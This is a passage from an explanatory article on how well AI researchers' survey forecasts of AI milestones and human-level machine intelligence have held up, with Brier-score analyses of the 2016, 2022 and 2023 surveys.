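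Respondents may still have overrated the difficulty of their own work. Alexander suggested that they knew AI research in detail and could see how hard each part would be to automate, whereas writing a bestseller seemed to need little more than skill with words. The later surveys fit this idea. In 2022 and 2023, respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers. When the 2023 respondents named a job likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

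Every respondent was an AI researcher, so the survey has no other group to compare them with. A better test would ask surgeons when AI will be able to do surgery and when it will be able to do AI research. Respondents also gave very late dates for AI proving theorems, and most of them were not mathematicians, so they may simply have thought that research of any kind was hard.

The fixed-years group's median forecast gave a 0% chance of automating AI research within ten years, which looks right for now. Even in mathematics, where there are no expensive experiments to run, the Riemann proof took months of expert-guided work, according to the reporting that Torres summarizes. The group's 1% chance of automation by 2036 is more doubtful, because OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed, and an "automated researcher"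 may fall short of the survey's definition. But 1% is reasonable only if a target like this has almost no chance of being even roughly right.

### Why all jobs came later than all tasks

Respondents expected full automation of labor 77 years later than HLMI, which is strange because jobs consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they can do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

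The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting did not create it. The median probability of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a thousandfold difference. The survey software assigned the two groups of questions at random, so they did not go to different kinds of people.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause. If respondents understood both questions to be about the same event, the gap is a huge framing effect. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, respondents may have seen less connection between tasks and jobs than the definitions imply. It may also have mattered that only the HLMI question assumed undisturbed science, and that questions about particular jobs came just before the one on full automation.

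The disruption assumption can't explain much of the gap. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of HLMI was 30% within 40 years if science continued undisturbed, while full automation had a 3% chance within 50 years. For both to be right, the chance of avoiding a major disruption for 40 years could be at most 10%, since 10% of 30% is 3%. Few researchers can have thought a disruption was that likely. The calculation is rough because the medians come from different groups, but it would have to be very wrong for the assumption to explain the gap.

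The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably base their estimate for "all occupations" on that job. The medians in the table are close, at 100 years for the last job and 90 for full automation, but they are inconsistent because all jobs can't be automated before one of them is. Respondents who had studied in Asia were similarly inconsistent as a group, with aggregate forecasts of 109 years for AI researchers and 104 for every occupation. People asked about "every task" don't have a particular job in mind, so they can more easily imagine machines doing all the tasks.

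Alexander wondered which job could possibly take another 40 years to automate after AI research. Machines that did that research could presumably help automate the rest. Many respondents may not have accepted this, since half thought it unlikely that AI doing nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years.

A third method in the survey gives some idea of which answer respondents would keep if they noticed the conflict. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. In 2023, extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is weak evidence for the HLMI date, because progress in separate research areas need not add up to a machine that can do every task.

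## What the scores say about the forecasters' skill

Some tasks were achieved earlier than forecast and others later, which would also have happened if the respondents had been guessing. Reviewers have checked several times whether the respondents did better than guessing, and the first results suggested that they did.

### The favorable reviews

In an early check, Zhang and colleagues estimated from the 2016 answers that respondents expected about four milestones to be reached by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. Two had been reached by then, poker and the full set of Atari games.

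In 2023, Levermore calculated a Brier score for the forecasts, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The respondents scored 0.21, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Levermore estimated that they had expected AI to achieve about nine of the 32 tasks by then, close to the ten he judged it had achieved.

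He also tested whether more cautious or more optimistic forecasts would have scored better. Respondents would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. So they seemed to be roughly right about the overall pace of progress.

In the same year, *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay for *Asterisk*, checked the tasks against the median respondent's dates. He found that six had come early and six were late, and that only Angry Birds had missed its 90% date. He was especially impressed by the forecast for the school essay, which respondents had dated to 2023, the year he judged that AI could write one.

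However, 2023 comes from the fixed-probabilities framing alone, and the aggregate date was 2026.

The even split between early and late tasks is also weak evidence about whether respondents knew which tasks would come first. All six of Alexander's early tasks were forecast for 2026, while the late ones were forecast for 2023 or before. Part of this pattern was unavoidable, because by 2023 a task forecast for 2026 could have arrived early but could not yet be late.

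### Did respondents know which tasks were easier?

A forecaster can be right about how many tasks AI will master without knowing which ones. Calibration is how closely probabilities match how often events happen, and discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen. The Brier score combines the two, so it helps to separate them in Levermore's score.

He used only the fixed-probabilities answers. He scored the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, although 6.5 years had passed, to allow for the year that labs have to build a system. He then rounded each task's probability down to the highest level whose forecast date had passed by then. For example, respondents gave translation a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven, so at 5.5 years he counted it as 10%. He rounded the few tasks that had not yet reached 10% up to that level.

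The table rebuilds his score from his grades. This and the other checks below are new calculations, except where they are credited to someone.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All tasks | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21, as Levermore reported. Most of the total comes from the six tasks that AI achieved despite a rounded probability of 10%. Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to respondents, but it barely changes the score. Interpolating linearly between each task's three dates to get the probability at 5.5 years, instead of rounding, gives 0.22.

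Someone who knew only that respondents expected nine of the 32 tasks (28%) to be achieved, and who gave every task a 28% probability, would also have scored about 0.22. Respondents' opinions about particular tasks therefore barely improved their score.

Levermore, however, saw slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would progress fastest. When he randomly reassigned their forecasts to different tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But he tried only one reassignment, and it scored worse than the average of 0.27 across all possible reassignments. About one in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts. Respondents may have known something about the order, but chance could also explain their result.

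Random reassignment is also an easy baseline to beat. The shuffled forecasts still include some very high or low probabilities, and they lose points whenever one of these is assigned to the wrong task, while a forecast of 28% for every task avoids those losses.

The case that respondents judged the pace correctly is stronger, though weaker than the published figures suggest. Under the rounding rule that Levermore describes, the later dates score 0.24 and the earlier ones 0.25. His figure of 0.27 for the later dates requires counting tasks that have not reached their 10% date as 0%. The real forecasts still beat both alternatives, but by a smaller margin.

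All these comparisons depend on a few disputed grades. Levermore marked the school essay milestone as not met, while Alexander marked it as met. Changing that grade raises the respondents' score from 0.21 to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for forecasting 28% every time. An earlier copy of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) gives a score of 0.19, which is what his table produces if explaining game moves is marked as not met. Changing either grade moves the score by more than the difference between the respondents and a constant forecast.

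### The score after ten years

Levermore left out the people who had been asked about fixed years because their earliest forecast, for ten years out, did not come due until June 2026. Their median probabilities for that date add up to 12.9, the number of tasks they expected to be achieved by then.

On a strict reading, AI has met nine of the 32 tasks: the five that were due, three with later dates and the Putnam competition. On a lenient reading, which adds the eight tasks AI has probably met, the total is 17. The respondents' figure of 12.9 is almost exactly halfway between the two counts, so they again seem to have been about right on the total.

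They did much less well on which tasks these would be.

| | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks met | 9 | 17 |
| Average probability given to those tasks | 43% | 42% |
| Average probability given to the other tasks | 39% | 38% |
| Brier score, fixed-years respondents | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Brier score for saying 40% every time | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Brier score, fixed-probabilities respondents | 0.35 | 0.33 |

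Respondents gave the milestones AI has met probabilities only about four percentage points higher than the rest. On both readings, they would have scored better by giving every milestone 40%, roughly their average. On the lenient reading, even 50% for every milestone would have scored better. Their worst mistakes included giving Angry Birds 90% and the Putnam 5%.

This does not prove that the respondents couldn't tell more feasible tasks from less feasible ones, because unsettled tasks count as failures in both readings. Labs may have been capable of Angry Birds and of StarCraft 2, which respondents had given a 70% chance. Counting these two games as feasible reverses the result, improving the respondents' scores to 0.21 and 0.25, better than the 0.23 and 0.28 for a constant forecast of 40%.

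The fixed-probabilities group did worse. It expected 18 tasks within ten years under Levermore's rounding, which the last row of the table uses. That is close to the lenient count, but the group was far too confident about particular tasks. It gave nine tasks a 90% chance within ten years or less, so about eight should have been feasible by June 2026. AI has clearly achieved two, poker and grouping unseen objects, and probably two more, sorting and factoid questions. The other five are phone banking, StarCraft 2, Angry Birds, half of Atari games after 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

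The group was well calibrated on these nine tasks only if labs can already do about four of those five but haven't shown it. That seems unlikely, especially for laundry, which several robotics companies have been working on. The people asked about fixed years gave the same nine tasks probabilities that add up to only 5.2, closer to the two or four that AI has met.

It is an open question which framing gives more accurate forecasts. These results favor asking for probabilities within fixed periods, even if Angry Birds and StarCraft 2 count as feasible. But they come from one set of tasks, and counting the remaining unsettled tasks as failures improves the more cautious group's scores.

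### The same questions in 2022

If the 2016 respondents had real insight into AI progress, similar researchers with six more years of evidence should have done at least as well. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents. To compare the answers, the team kept all the original tasks, including those they thought AI had already achieved.

The results changed Alexander's mind about the 2016 forecasts. He counted nine tasks that AI had achieved by 2023, all of them before the median date from the 2022 survey. For eight of them, respondents gave less than a 10% chance of success that early. They expected AI to master poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus beat professionals. They expected it to write simple Python and group unseen objects in 2025, though by Alexander's reckoning AI had done both in 2021. The correlation between the expected and actual order of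 the achievements was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander's count of nine early tasks and none late exaggerates the problem, because the earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could have been late when he was writing. The dates for Angry Birds (2024) and StarCraft 2 (2025) have since passed without a clear success, so the 2022 group was not too cautious about everything. Its forecasts for the eight tasks it gave such low probabilities are harder to excuse.

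Alexander considered whether the questions had misled respondents. Someone asked when AI will be able to win at poker may assume that it can't yet, or that the question means something harder than what Pluribus did. He answered this objection with five tasks that no system had met when respondents answered but that, by his grading, ChatGPT met when OpenAI released it a few months later. These were not trick questions, yet respondents had expected the tasks to take between four and ten years.

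This is a good answer, though it partly relies on generous grades. Three of the five tasks are sorting and answering the two kinds of factual question, which AI has probably, but not certainly, done under the full written conditions. But the worst errors were on the other two, which AI can clearly do. Respondents expected to wait ten years for AI to give good answers to questions without definite answers, and nine years for it to explain game moves.

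### Naming a distance instead of a date

Alexander suggested that many people answer these questions by choosing a wait that sounds right for a task of that difficulty. They might choose six years for a task that is hard but on which people are making progress. Someone who thinks this way will say 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the first answer will look much better than the second, although the same reasoning produced both.

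He compared this with Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that people always seem to predict that transformative AI is about 30 years away.

If respondents had a particular year in mind, and learned nothing that changed it, their dates should have stayed the same between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If they had a fixed number of years from the present in mind, their dates should have moved later by six years. Alexander found that the median date moved later by three years, halfway between the two.

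Nine of the 32 dates behind that median moved by a year or less, and twelve moved later by five years or more. Respondents' liking for round numbers seems to explain much of this split. In 2016, fifteen tasks had a median wait of exactly ten years, and in 2022, sixteen had a median wait of exactly five. A task that went from ten years to five, such as transcription, slipped by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. A task that respondents put about five years away in both surveys, such as folding laundry, slipped by nearly six.

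Respondents shortened many of their estimates as time passed, but in coarse steps. They also changed their minds completely about some tasks. Their median date for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 in the 2016 survey to 2027, and AI reached that milestone in 2025. The later forecast was much better, and nobody could have arrived at it by predicting the same number of years ahead as before.

The best way to test Alexander's idea is to ask the same people the same question twice. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 by recontacting all 352 original respondents. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. This group's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. If they had still thought HLMI was the same number of years away, the date would have moved only to about 2065. They may have become more pessimistic, but with only 49 people the change could easily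 be noise.

Answers from researchers who were new to the survey in 2019 also don't fit the idea that forecasters keep placing milestones the same number of years away. These researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 tasks, even though the 2019 question required AI to have publicly achieved the task. For example, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner. People may still think in terms of years from the present when they answer, but they change the number of years often enough that this can't account for all the results.

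### How the long-range date moved

The forecast date for HLMI did not steadily slip later. The aggregate date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Had HLMI stayed the same number of years away, the 2022 date would have been 2067. In the 2023 survey, little more than a year later, the date was 2047, according to Grace and colleagues.

ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation for the shift in the HLMI forecast, and a large response to important news can be reasonable. But the dates for the 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average between those surveys. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 forecasts and found that 15 had later dates than in 2016, although HLMI had an earlier one. These answers are consistent, since most of the tasks were still expected long before 2047. But they suggest that respondents did not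 base their HLMI date, which covers every task, on their views about particular tasks.

The scores are limited evidence of how well respondents can forecast human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Levermore warned that accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation in 2019 between a respondent's dates for the tasks and their date for HLMI. If the two forecasts are largely unrelated, accurate task forecasts give little reason to trust the HLMI forecasts.

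The survey team now openly doubts the experts' accuracy. Grace and colleagues see signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked." They note that respondents disagree so much that few can be close to the truth, although an average of many poor guesses can still be good. In 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* called the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommended treating them as rough estimates. It also defended collecting them, because policymakers have to act on some view of the future, and many informed guesses are often better than one person's unstated guess.

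AI Impacts ran a further survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. As of early 2026, the most recent HLMI date from a large expert survey was still 2047, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The report lists a shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. The 2016 tasks help to reduce that shortage, but fifteen of the 32 still have no clear outcome after ten years.
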